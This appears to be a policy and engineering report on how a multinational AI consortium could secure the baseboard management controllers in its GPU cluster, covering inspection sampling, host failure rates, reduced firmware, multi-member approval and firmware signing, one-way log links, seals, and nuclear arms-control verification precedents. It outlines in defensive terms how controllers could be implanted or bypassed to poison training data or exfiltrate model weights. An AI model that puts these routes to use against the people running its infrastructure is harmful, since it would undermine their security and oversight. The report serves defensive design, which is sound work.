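| Altered controllers | Chance of finding at least one in 300 inspections (50 hours) | In 1,000 inspections (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 | 27% | 67% |
| 10 | 46% | 89% |
| 50 | 95.5% | More than 99.9% |

These figures hold only if technicians recognise every altered controller they inspect. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 with 300 inspections would fall to about 78 percent. The sample also has to be unpredictable, because a member that knew which servers the technicians would open could leave those alone or restore the genuine firmware beforehand.

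Sampling is a good deterrent against large-scale tampering, such as using thousands of controllers to send out a model's weights, but it offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one. A single host may handle enough text for an attacker to poison the training data, and a management server's controller could give access to much of the cluster. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered controller, technicians would have to inspect 4,750 of the 5,000, which is almost as much work as inspecting them all.

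If technicians inspected a different 300 controllers every month, they would take 17 months to get through the cluster, and someone could alter a controller the day after its inspection. A more practical plan is to require attestation from every controller at each start, read the flash of every management server's controller directly, and sample the rest. Technicians could also use the sample to check whether the attestation reports match what is in the flash. But an attacker who had defeated the root-of-trust chip on one ordinary server would still have a 94 percent chance of escaping detection in each round of 300 inspections.

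## Can an AI cluster run without these controllers, or with simpler ones?

An AI cluster could probably run with far simpler controllers than it has now, and checking thousands of them would be easier if each one did less. But a buyer of current GPU systems can't remove the controllers altogether, because the makers deliver the accelerators' firmware through them. How many controller functions a consortium could give up during a training run depends on how often hosts fail and how many of those failures a technician could fix by hand.

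### How often hosts fail

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for firmware upgrades and similar work, and attributed about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automation handled almost all of the stops, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

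That is 466 / 54 = 8.6 interruptions a day. If failures grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 53 a day.

Meta's newer figures fall on both sides of that estimate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. But the team's job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a little over half the Llama 3 rate. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer B200 GPUs.

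The table assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | Per day | Same rate at 10,000 GPUs | Same rate at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 8.6 | 5 | 53 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 9 | 3 | 29 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 0.3 | 6 | 61 |

The counts are not strictly comparable because Lablup's includes poor performance as well as breakdowns. Still, a consortium with 10,000 accelerators should expect between three and eight failures a day.

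### How many failures need a controller

Most failures can be fixed without a baseboard management controller. Of Lablup's 17 failures, two were memory errors that require only restarting the job, and six were faults that require resetting a GPU, which software on the host can normally do. Two required rebooting the host, and in two more the host was unreachable. The other five didn't fit any of these types.

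An administrator can reboot a host from its own operating system as long as that system still responds, so the controller was probably essential in about four of the 17 cases at most, unless some of the five unclassified cases also needed it. At 10,000 accelerators, that share would be one or two hosts a day. The sample is tiny, but the pattern in Meta's 32,000-GPU job seems similar. Kernel faults, which usually cleared when the server rebooted, caused 5.8 percent of that job's interruptions.

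A technician could walk to one or two hosts a day and press the power button. The job wouldn't have to wait for the technician, because operators keep spare servers running. Lablup's cluster kept 3 of its 63 servers as spares. If six of 1,250 servers failed every day and each waited a full day for a technician, six extra spares would cover them.

A consortium that gave up remote restarts could also keep much of its automation. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 percent effective training time over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Such a system mainly finds the faulty host, drops it and restarts the job elsewhere, and none of these steps inherently requires a BMC.

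At 100,000 accelerators, the same share would require a dozen or more visits a day, which makes the option less attractive. Each visit also gives someone physical access to an open rack, so the consortium would be replacing a remote risk with a physical one.

### Heat, leaks and firmware

Cooling control is harder to give up. Oxide Computer, an American company that designs its own servers, replaced the BMC with a much smaller processor but left temperature control on it. Oxide explains in a design document that temperature control has to continue when the host has hung. The small processor adjusts the fans and cuts the server's main power if it can't keep the parts within their temperature limits. Liquid-cooled racks also need a way to detect a leak and cut the power. These jobs require sensors and a power switch, but not a web page with user accounts.

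Most firmware updates can wait. Meta's automated maintenance, including firmware and Linux upgrades, interrupted the Llama 3 job about once a day, but a consortium could postpone all such maintenance except urgent security fixes until its own run ended.

Setting up a new server is different because it may require the controller. Cisco's (2026) guide to one GPU server starts once the controller is reachable, then covers firmware and the operating system. A consortium could leave the controllers fully functional during installation and restrict them before training starts.

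### Six ways to have less controller

| Approach | What it stops | What remains | What operators lose | Current GPU systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching functions off | Attacks through those functions | Other functions, and hostile firmware that ignores the setting | Remote console and disks, older tools | Partly available |
| Reduced OpenBMC firmware | The same attacks, plus anyone switching the functions back on | Flaws in the remaining code | The same, and perhaps the maker's support | Needs the maker's cooperation |
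| Small service processor | Attacks on a large Linux system and its logins | Control of power and startup | Most remote management features | Not in the NVIDIA systems discussed here |
| Cloud company's own design | Direct network access to the BMC | The company's own management hardware | Independence from that company | Only on that company's servers |
| Removable management card | Implants on a card that technicians replace | Everything an installed card can do | Use of the server during a swap | Compute trays have a separate BMC module |
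| Write-blocking switch | Permanent changes to firmware | Code in working memory, and saved settings | Remote firmware updates | No documented product |

### Switching functions off

Moore closed his talk with a prioritized list of controls. Disabling IPMI came first, followed by disabling the host interface and giving every device its own username and password. An attacker who doesn't know the username has a harder time collecting the password-derived value that IPMI gives out.

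Operators of NVIDIA's DGX H100 and H200 GPU servers can allow all IPMI commands from the host, limit them, or hide IPMI from the host completely. Chamorro and Weekly write that Cloudflare restricts which programs on a host can contact the controller instead of blocking them all, because it still uses that link for updates and monitoring.

The DGX B300 instructions in NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* include a full power cycle with an IPMI tool, so an operator who had turned IPMI off might have to turn it on again for updates or find another way to cut the power.

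The bigger weakness is that the controller's own firmware enforces these settings, so an implant in the firmware can ignore them. The settings do protect against someone who has no administrator account on the controller.

If each controller has its own network port, a consortium could unplug the management cables for the whole run. Fans and emergency shutdown would still work, and nobody could reach the controllers, or send weights out through them, over those cables. The operators would lose remote restarts and the controllers' sensor readings. They would also have to disable the host interface and confirm that no controller could switch to the shared port.

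### Building a smaller firmware

A feature left out of the firmware can't be switched back on. Chamorro and Weekly expected OpenBMC to let Cloudflare specify and build its own version of the firmware, with its own certificates, finer control over accounts and faster patches. A consortium could go further and leave out IPMI, virtual media, the remote console and the web page, while keeping power control, sensors and signed updates.

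Leaving out IPMI would have avoided the flaws that Moore's team found in OpenBMC's IPMI login. A smaller program would also be less work for each member to review, and to compile and compare with the others' builds.

The main obstacle is the signature check, which would reject the consortium's reduced firmware just as it would an intruder's. NVIDIA or the server maker would have to either sign the reduced version or let the hardware accept another key. A vendor might also refuse to support a rack that runs unfamiliar firmware, so the members should settle this in the purchase contract, while they still have some bargaining power.

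### Oxide's service processor

Oxide went further and wrote a new open-source operating system, Hubris, for a much smaller chip. Bryan Cantrill, Oxide's chief technology officer, explains in *Hubris and Humility* (2021) that the company had expected to use an existing open-source system but found none that offered quite what it wanted for security and robustness.

In a later talk, Cantrill complained that an ordinary BMC is a complete multi-user computer, often running a very old version of Linux. He conceded that Oxide's service processor is partly equivalent to a BMC, but nobody logs in to it as a user. It monitors temperatures and power, controls the server's power-on sequence and provides a serial console, and "that is about it".

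Under the rule in Oxide's design document, complex work goes to the host, which has more memory and better debugging tools. The service processor keeps only what the machine needs to start, what must be safe when the host fails, and what the host can't do quickly enough. Parts inventory and most device monitoring therefore move to the host.

The small chip still has a lot of power over the server. It controls access to the flash that holds the host's boot firmware until it hands control to the host. The document also favours having the service processor give the host the memory modules' size and timing data. This would stop a compromised host from rewriting that data, as in some versions of BadRAM. But hostile code on the service processor could then supply a false size. Oxide reduces this risk with a separate root of trust that hashes the service processor's flash at startup.

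A consortium can't move this design into an NVIDIA rack, because Oxide designed almost everything around the chips itself, including the rack, the servers and the switch. Its documentation describes general-purpose compute servers with a single AMD Milan processor, not GPU trays. The design is useful to the consortium mainly as evidence of how little a controller needs to do, rather than as a product it could order.

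### What the large cloud companies do

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, puts its own management cards between the BMC and everyone else. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a private connection from these cards to the BMC, "if one is present in the server design". The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust and manages the other components' firmware.

When customers rent a whole server, the Nitro Controller runs the main board through that private connection and a security chip, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. AWS has therefore kept the BMC in some servers but doesn't leave it open to the customer. This should block the route Eclypsium used in its Cloudborne experiment at IBM.

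The arrangement suits a cloud provider with many customers. In a consortium of equals, it would give whoever controls the Nitro Controller the same power that the members were trying to take away from the BMC. The members would also have to train on AWS's servers, since a buyer can't add the Nitro design to an NVIDIA rack.

### Cards that technicians can remove

The Open Compute Project, in which companies share data-centre designs, has a standard for moving the BMC and security functions from the motherboard onto a separate card, the DC-SCM. Electronic Design lists Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the companies adopting it. Dropbox argued for an earlier standard card because a company could secure one design and keep it when its servers changed.

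A consortium would value a removable card mainly because it is easier to inspect. Technicians could swap in a card that the members had already checked and take the old one to a laboratory, where every member could examine it while the server was back in use. The swap still interrupts work. Lenovo's *Remove the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM)* requires the technician to switch the server off, disconnect all its cables and open the top cover.

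Members could even supply their own cards. Cloudflare (2023) published one that it had designed with Lenovo. The card's specification, Open Compute Project's *Project Argus* (2023), has sections on a hardware root of trust and secure boot for the controller. Google's *DC SCM compatible FPGA based open source BMC hardware platform* (2022) describes open cards developed with the engineering company Antmicro and built on chips whose circuits the owner can reprogram. Antmicro (2025) later released a fully open-source reference design for version 2.1 of the standard. Antmicro's *Open hardware DC‑SCM 2.1 OpenBMC FPGA LTPI DC-MHS* describes the company's test board, which sits between the card and the motherboard and exposes many of the signals. Such a board might help members check that a card behaves as designed.

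If a card is easy to replace, an intruder can easily replace it too, so the members would need seals, serial numbers and a record of who opened each server.

Current GPU racks put some of their controllers on modules. Lenovo lists one BMC card in each GB300 compute tray, and NVIDIA describes a BMC module in the GB200 tray, but neither description shows that a standard DC-SCM would fit. Even if one did, swapping these modules would replace only 18 of the 89 controllers in a GB200 rack, leaving others in place, including those on the BlueField cards.

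### Blocking writes to the flash

A physical switch that blocks writing to the controller's flash would stop an intruder from installing permanent firmware, whatever password they had. Anything they ran in the controller's memory would disappear when the controller next restarted. The consortium would have to force that restart by cutting mains power, since restarting the host doesn't restart the controller.

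The closest example in production is at AWS, which says it uses hardware to block all writes to non-volatile storage. No similar block is documented for the NVIDIA systems discussed here.

A switch that protects only the firmware would not have blocked the hostile code that Moore hid in saved settings, because the controller normally needs to write to those settings. A safer design would block those writes too and load approved settings at every start. Members should also test that writes fail, because on many flash chips the protection pin only locks the register that sets which areas are protected.

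The drawback is that somebody has to visit each device before an update. At two minutes each, unlocking the 12,371 controllers in the GB200 example would take about 412 hours, and locking them again would take as long. That might be acceptable between runs, but during a run the members would have to choose between leaving a known flaw unfixed and interrupting the run for a long time.

### Why the GPU makers' boards limit the choice

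All of these approaches face the same obstacle in a GPU server, which is that vendors use the BMC to update firmware. The DGX B300 instructions describe updating the GPU tray through the BMC, including the firmware for the GPUs, the switches between them and the root-of-trust chips. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* describes updating NVIDIA's H100 board through Dell's controller. It warns that the update can fail when the server is off, because the controller then doesn't list the board. Lenovo also sends new boot firmware to the GB300 compute tray through the BMC.

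A replacement controller would have to reproduce these functions or leave the accelerators with old firmware. The consortium would probably need NVIDIA's documentation and help, and might have to repeat the work for each new generation of hardware.

New code also brings new faults, and OpenBMC still had critical ones after years of public development. Oxide's much smaller system has had more ordinary faults. Oxide (2025) describes one in the service processor that engineers could not at first reproduce. They eventually made a repair, assumed it had worked, and went back to other work. A consortium that writes or trims its own firmware therefore needs a permanent team to test and patch it. For a single cluster, switching functions off and unplugging cables during the run would be cheaper, and the members could do both without waiting for a new controller.

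## How could member states share control of the controllers?

Even controllers with few functions need someone to hold their passwords and approve their firmware. A consortium could set this up so that no member can do either alone. Staff would send commands through a jointly run gateway, several members would have to sign each firmware version, and every member would receive its own copy of the logs. Most of this needs only ordinary technology, but the joint arrangement is still a proposal, and it would slow urgent repairs.

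### Who could misuse a controller

| Party | What it holds | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | The building, its power supply and legal power over the people in it | Open the servers, order staff to cooperate, keep other members out |
| Home state of the chip or firmware maker | Legal power over the company that signs the firmware | Order a special signed version, or hold back an update |
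| The operator's administrators | Controller passwords and management software | Restart, reconfigure or update any server |
| Other members' seconded staff | Accounts, often limited ones, and a pass to the building | Use a flaw to gain full rights, or pass on what they learn |
| Repair contractors | Open servers, spare parts and diagnostic tools | Swap a board, or write to its flash chip |

One state can appear in several rows. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. The clusters would be on US soil, and the US national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. If that project bought NVIDIA racks, the United States would also have legal power over the company that signs much of their firmware. The first three rows would then belong largely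 to the United States.

Seconded staff may also spy for a state outside the consortium. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen seconded to the Manhattan Project who spied for the Soviet Union. A secondee can be dangerous even when the member that sent them is loyal, so rules that only guard members against each other's governments would miss someone like him.

### What proposals for joint AI projects specify

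Proposals for joint AI projects give more detail on votes and buildings than on administrator accounts. In the partnership Belfield proposes, the US government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting the other members. He considers spreading the cluster over several countries but expects this to be less efficient, less secure and harder to monitor. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the training was distributed.

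*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single facility with a world monopoly on advanced AI. It would have specialised hardware with no internet connection, staff divided into compartments, and a site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. A neutral site would keep control of the building (the first row of the table) away from the most powerful members, but the host country would still have that control, and somebody would still have to administer the servers.

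The most specific plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The plan would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches, to guard against the United States taking over the data centres. If technically feasible, the members would also split the encrypted model weights between them, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

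The note suggests nine founders, so six would have to agree and any four could block the rest. This protects stored weights, but not weights in use during training, when the accelerators need them in readable form. The kill switches would also be vulnerable if they worked through the management network, because whoever controlled that network on site could disconnect them.

Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join. So Taiwan, which has the most legal power over the BMC chip designers ASPEED and Nuvoton, would have no founder's vote.

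Under Forethought's plan, the United States would keep control of day-to-day operation. Other countries would have real influence over only a small number of decisions, which Forethought says makes the plan more feasible. Restarting a server or updating its controller would normally count as day-to-day work. *Building CERN for AI*, a European alternative from the Centre for Future Generations, gives ultimate control to the member countries through a board of representatives. The board could set policy for the controllers but couldn't check each command.

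### The ordinary defences

A consortium should start with the same precautions as any other data centre. On 14 June 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*. Neal Ziring, an NSA technical director, said that organisations frequently overlook the security of these controllers (NSA 2023). CISA (2023) singled out passwords, firmware updates and network separation.

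Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* quotes the recommendations at length. The main ones are:

- Change default passwords as soon as possible and give each administrator a separate account.
- Put the controllers on their own VLAN, limit which machines can contact them, and limit or block their internet access.
- Check for updates every month or every quarter.
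- Monitor the integrity data that some controllers send to a security chip, and collect copies of the firmware to look for unexpected changes.
- Patch and protect an unused controller too, because somebody may connect it one day.

NSA and CISA also recommend moving sensitive work to newer hardware, since older servers may have no way to monitor the controller's firmware. According to Industrial Cyber, the agencies warn that a security chip on the host does not guarantee that anyone is collecting data about the controller.

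The advice based on Moore's 2026 research is similar but more specific about connections. Moore's list includes unique passwords and a disabled host interface. Network World also recommends using a dedicated management port instead of a shared one, and blocking IPMI in the network as well as on the controller. The network block helps because hostile firmware can't change a rule on a separate switch.

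Cloudflare already does much of this. Chamorro and Weekly write that its management networks are reachable only inside each data centre, and that staff must connect through jump hosts, intermediate computers that control access. The company disables default accounts and logs every login, power change and firmware update on its controllers.

### Why a consortium needs more

These precautions protect an organisation that trusts its own administrators, but a consortium has no administrators whom every member trusts. Whoever manages a precaution can undo it. A VLAN is a setting on a network switch, so whoever configures the switch can connect the controllers to another network. Whoever runs the password store can obtain the controllers' unique passwords. Whoever sets the reference values for an integrity check can approve altered firmware, and whoever runs the log server can delete the entry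 that records the approval.

Splitting these jobs between members helps only a little. If one member runs the switches and another runs the password store, neither can do the other's job, but each can still misuse its own. The more powerful actions should each require two or more members to take part.

### Commands that need two members

Under such a rule, no administrator would know a controller's password. To restart a server, an administrator would send a request to a gateway, the only computer allowed to contact the controllers. Once a colleague from another member state approved the request, the gateway would log in to the controller and send the command.

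In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, only one or two hosts a day are likely to need a restart through the controller, so approvals would take minutes a day. The larger expense would be keeping people from two member states on duty at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so each post needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Two posts would need about ten people, which is affordable for a cluster of this size.

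Updates need a different procedure, because approving one separately for each of the 12,371 controllers in the GB200 example would take 206 hours at a minute per approval. The two members could instead approve a whole batch, specifying the firmware's hash, the controllers' serial numbers and the hours when the gateway may install the update. They should start with one rack, since an error in a batch could disable thousands of controllers at once.

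The gateway would be the most valuable target in the building, because it would hold every password. Two members could each run half of it. The first half would hold the passwords, and the second would block the first half's connection to the controllers. After an approval, the second half would open the connection to one named controller for, say, ten minutes. The member with the passwords could still send a command other than the approved one in that time, but only to that controller, and the other member would have a record of when it was sent.

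An implant already in the controller can reset the host without a command, so none of this restrains it. Two members could also collude. If the host interface stayed on, an administrator with full rights on a host could reach that host's controller without using the gateway.

### Firmware that several members must sign

The same idea applies to firmware, where the stakes are higher because one altered package could reach every controller of its type. Each member would review a new version, compile it if it had the source code, and sign it only if the members' results agreed. A controller would get the new version only after enough members had signed it.

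If k of n members must sign each version, any k can approve a hostile one, and any n − k + 1 can block a good one. With five members and four required signatures, three members cannot approve a hostile version, but any two can block a patch. The last column of the table assumes that each member independently has a 90 percent chance of signing a good patch within the time allowed.

| Signatures needed out of five | Members needed to push a hostile version | Members needed to block a patch | Chance that a good patch is on time |
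|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 92% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 59% |

The 90 percent figure is illustrative, and real delays would not be independent, because members might all be waiting for the same answer from the manufacturer. But the last two rows show why unanimity is a poor rule. Although it protects best against hostile firmware, it also lets any single member block the fix for a known flaw.

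The simpler way to produce the signatures is for each member to have its own key and for the checking device to count the valid signatures, which also records who approved what. The other way is to split one key among the members. The result looks like a single ordinary signature, so it suits a chip that checks only one.

Members can split a key by each holding one point on a curve. To require four members out of five, they choose a curve of the form f(x) = s + ax + bx² + cx³, where s is the secret key and a, b and c are random numbers. The first member gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any four points determine the curve and therefore s, while three points are consistent with every possible value of s. Real systems do this arithmetic within a finite set of numbers. If the members combine their points on one computer, that computer holds the whole key. More elaborate methods avoid this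 by having each member calculate part of the signature and combining only those parts.

Since a consortium can't simply add its own key to current NVIDIA controllers, the members could put their check in the gateway, which would refuse to install any firmware version without four signatures. NVIDIA's home state could then no longer send the cluster a special version through the gateway without the others' approval. It could still block a patch by stopping NVIDIA from signing it. The gateway also can't stop someone who bypasses it, such as a technician who writes directly to the flash with a programmer. A check in the controller's root-of-trust chip would be stronger, but the manufacturer would have to build it in.

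### Fixing a flaw in 21 days

The MegaRAC flaw CVE-2024-54085 suggests how fast the members would have to work. According to NIST's entry, CISA gave US agencies 21 days, until 16 July 2025, to apply the manufacturer's fix or stop using the product. The flaw had already been public for about three months when the 21 days began.

If five members took ten days to review a patch and two more days to sign it, the operators would have nine days to test and install it. That is tight but possible if the review starts when the manufacturer releases the patch. A member that looked for updates only once a quarter, the slower schedule in the NSA and CISA guidance, could start its review after the whole period had passed.

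If the members agree that three signatures are enough in an emergency, they also have to decide who can declare one. If three members can, then three members can push a hostile version by declaring an emergency, and three becomes the effective threshold for every update.

A better way to gain time would be to give any single member the right to close the gateway or demand that operators disable a vulnerable feature, because neither step puts new code on a controller. For CVE-2024-54085, operators might have had to close the Redfish host interface as well as the management network, because NIST describes the login bypass as working through that interface. With both closed, the members could take longer to review the patch and would lose only remote restarts in the meantime.

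A member could also misuse its right to close the gateway, closing it repeatedly to delay the model. This would be a nuisance but would not stop the run, since most failures can be fixed without a controller. The other members would know who had done it.

### Readings that travel one way

Member states will want to receive sensor readings and logs in their own capitals. An ordinary connection could also carry commands back into the cluster. A one-way link physically prevents this. For example, an optical fibre can have a light source at the inner end and only a light sensor at the outer end, so nobody outside can send anything through it, even with valid passwords.

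Redfish can't run over a one-way link, because its client sends requests and waits for responses. A collector inside the building would have to query the controllers and send the results out. The receiver can't request missing messages, so the collector should number its messages and send each one more than once. If the outward link were the only connection, nobody could administer the cluster remotely, and everyone who approves commands would have to be on site.

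A one-way link does nothing against theft, since stolen weights also travel outwards. It still needs the cap on outgoing data.

Each member should have its own link and receive every log entry at the same time. If the host state later altered its copy, it would no longer match the other four. A gap in the numbering would also reveal a deleted entry. The most useful entries would come from the gateway and the network switches, because a hostile controller can omit entries from its own log. The members should send the data in readable form and agree on every field, or nobody could tell whether a log message also contained secret information.

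### Seals and spare parts

A technician repairing a server can bypass all these rules by replacing the controller's board. The members can put seals on the servers and racks, record the seal numbers, and send two people from different members to every repair. Seals don't prevent anyone from opening a server, but they let the other members detect it, provided they check the seals and the seals are hard to copy.

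Spare parts need the same care, since a spare board is an easy place to put an implant. The members could lock the spares in a room that opens only with keys from two members, and choose at random which spare to use. They could also choose some at random to take home and dismantle.

Member states could spend too much effort on visible measures. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) points out that measures that are mostly for show are always easier than real security, and can serve as placeholders in negotiations until stricter ones are agreed. Seals and joint inspections are easy to show to visitors, whereas an agreement about signing keys is hard to negotiate and gives them nothing to look at. A consortium that settled the seals first and postponed the keys would leave the most powerful part unprotected.

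### The precedent in nuclear arms control

Negotiators of nuclear arms agreements have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds the plutonium the host has declared, but the host can't let the inspector learn the details of its weapons. They need an instrument that both trust. The host has to be sure that it doesn't leak secrets, which specialists call certification, and the inspector has to be sure that its readings are accurate, which they call authentication.

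Doing either one is fairly easy, but each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way round this:

1. Both sides design the instrument together.
2. The host makes several copies and checks them all.
3. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement, and at least one more to take home.
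4. The inspector examines the second copy at home in any way it likes.
5. Both sides lock away the remaining copies under joint seal as spares.
6. They test the chosen instrument together and then use it.

The host never has to let the inspector take apart the instrument that will measure its weapons, but it can't know which copies the inspector will take away. Suppose the host makes ten copies and tampers with t of them, and the inspector picks one at random to use and two to take home. Cheating succeeds only if the copy in use is altered and the two taken home are not, which has a probability of (t / 10) × ((10 − t) / 9) × ((9 − t) / 8). The host's best choice is to alter three, which gives it a 17.5 percent chance of success and a 53 percent chance that the inspector takes home an altered copy. This assumes that the inspector recognises an altered copy when examining it in its laboratory.

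The steps depend on both sides guarding their copies throughout. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that people often invoke random selection without understanding well how it would work in practice.

### What the two sides built

Russia's nuclear laboratory in Sarov built some of these ideas into an instrument called the AVNG, under a contract between US and Russian laboratories. The AVNG measured a sealed container and used only red or green lights to show whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was below 0.1.

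Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe in *AVNG Authentication Features* how the design made cheating harder. Both countries wrote the specifications, and the builders used simple modules with clear functions. The instrument had one computer for measuring and one for control, and the control computer could not send information to the measuring one. The measuring computer therefore couldn't detect whether an item was secret or an open test item, and had to treat both the same way. This is the clearest working example of a one-way link between states that distrust each other, although it joined two computers inside one instrument rather than two networks.

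The demonstration took place over three days in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the American observers sat in a conference room while the instrument ran in a secure area they could not enter. They followed the work by telephone and watched a video of it each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to appear in that day's film. They also chose one of the plutonium samples to be measured.

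The instrument gave correct results for the known samples. When the operators opened a door during a secret measurement, pressed the emergency button or cut the power, it shut down as designed. The United States had demonstrated its own instrument to a Russian delegation. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the visitors chose a sample for a repeat measurement and were allowed to examine the equipment up close.

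These demonstrations did not settle whether an inspector could trust the instrument. Thron and colleagues wrote that such a system generally offers many layers of confidence, not certainty. Glaser, Barak and colleagues wrote in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020) that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an instrument of this kind. They found only one case of a US device being certified for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, and the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

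Their own answer was to make the electronics much simpler. They used a 1970s processor design and stored the secret reference data, just 12 numbers, on a punched card. A card reader is simple enough for both sides to understand. Another proposal, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, has the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supply its firmware.

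### Where the comparison fails

The instruments were far simpler than a server's controller, but *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* still describes them as difficult and slow to check because of their complexity. MacArthur and colleagues would bar both sides from including a "black box", a part that the other side doesn't fully understand. A controller with a commercial chip, a Linux system and NVIDIA's own root of trust contains several such parts.

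An inspector needs only one working instrument and can take its duplicate apart, but a cluster needs all of its thousands of controllers working at once for months, and they need patches during that time. Examining a clean duplicate would reveal little about a controller that somebody altered later.

Under arms agreements, each party also usually both inspects and is inspected. MacArthur and colleagues point out that a host has a reason to behave because it will be the inspector on the next visit. If the whole cluster is in one country, that country is always the host. Spreading the data centres over several members, as Forethought suggests, would restore some of this balance but would be less efficient, as Belfield describes.

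The comparison works much better for the equipment the consortium would build for itself. The consortium would need only a few gateways, log collectors and one-way links, which could be simple. The members could design them together, make ten of each, pick some at random to use and take others home. They could also copy the AVNG's response to intrusion, since a gateway that shut down when someone opened its case would interrupt remote restarts but not the training run.

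### What exists and what it would cost

| Measure | Status | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network, unique passwords, host interface off | Standard advice, partly in use | Any trusted administrator can undo it |
| Logs of logins, restarts and updates | In use at Cloudflare | One operator holds them |
| One-way link between distrustful parties | Built into the AVNG | No remote administration |
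| Seals and random choices by visiting observers | Used in the 2009 demonstration | Staff time, and seals only reveal tampering |
| Kill switches for all founding members | Proposal by Forethought | One member might stop the run |
| Approval of commands by two members | Proposal for this use | About ten staff, and a valuable gateway to protect |
| Firmware signed by four of five members | Proposal for this use | Two members can block a patch |
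| Duplicates taken home for inspection | Proposal by MacArthur and colleagues | Extra copies and constant custody |

Joint approval and joint signing, the two most useful measures in the table, are untested in this setting. A consortium could first try them on a small cluster and measure the delays. If members took six weeks to sign a harmless update, they would learn that the four-signature rule was too slow before they had to rely on it.

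### Emergency access

Switching power off must not require approval from two members. If coolant is leaking onto live equipment, the nearest person has to be able to cut the power, and the automatic cut-offs should work without the gateway. Switching a rack off loses some training time but doesn't give anyone control of it. Switching it back on should need approval from two members, because an attacker who has changed a host's boot settings needs the host to restart for the changes to take effect.

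In case the gateway fails, the members could keep an emergency password for each controller in a sealed envelope, inside a safe that needs keys from two members to open. After using a password, they would change it and check that controller's flash directly before trusting the controller again.

The hardest emergency is a political one, in which the host state sends the other members' staff home. The host would then hold the building and all the controllers, and no signing rule would stop its technicians from rewriting flash chips or replacing boards. The other members would at least know at once, because they would stop receiving logs. They could refuse to help decrypt the stored weights, and could use a kill switch if it still worked. If the switch failed, the host would also have the readable weights in the accelerators' memory.
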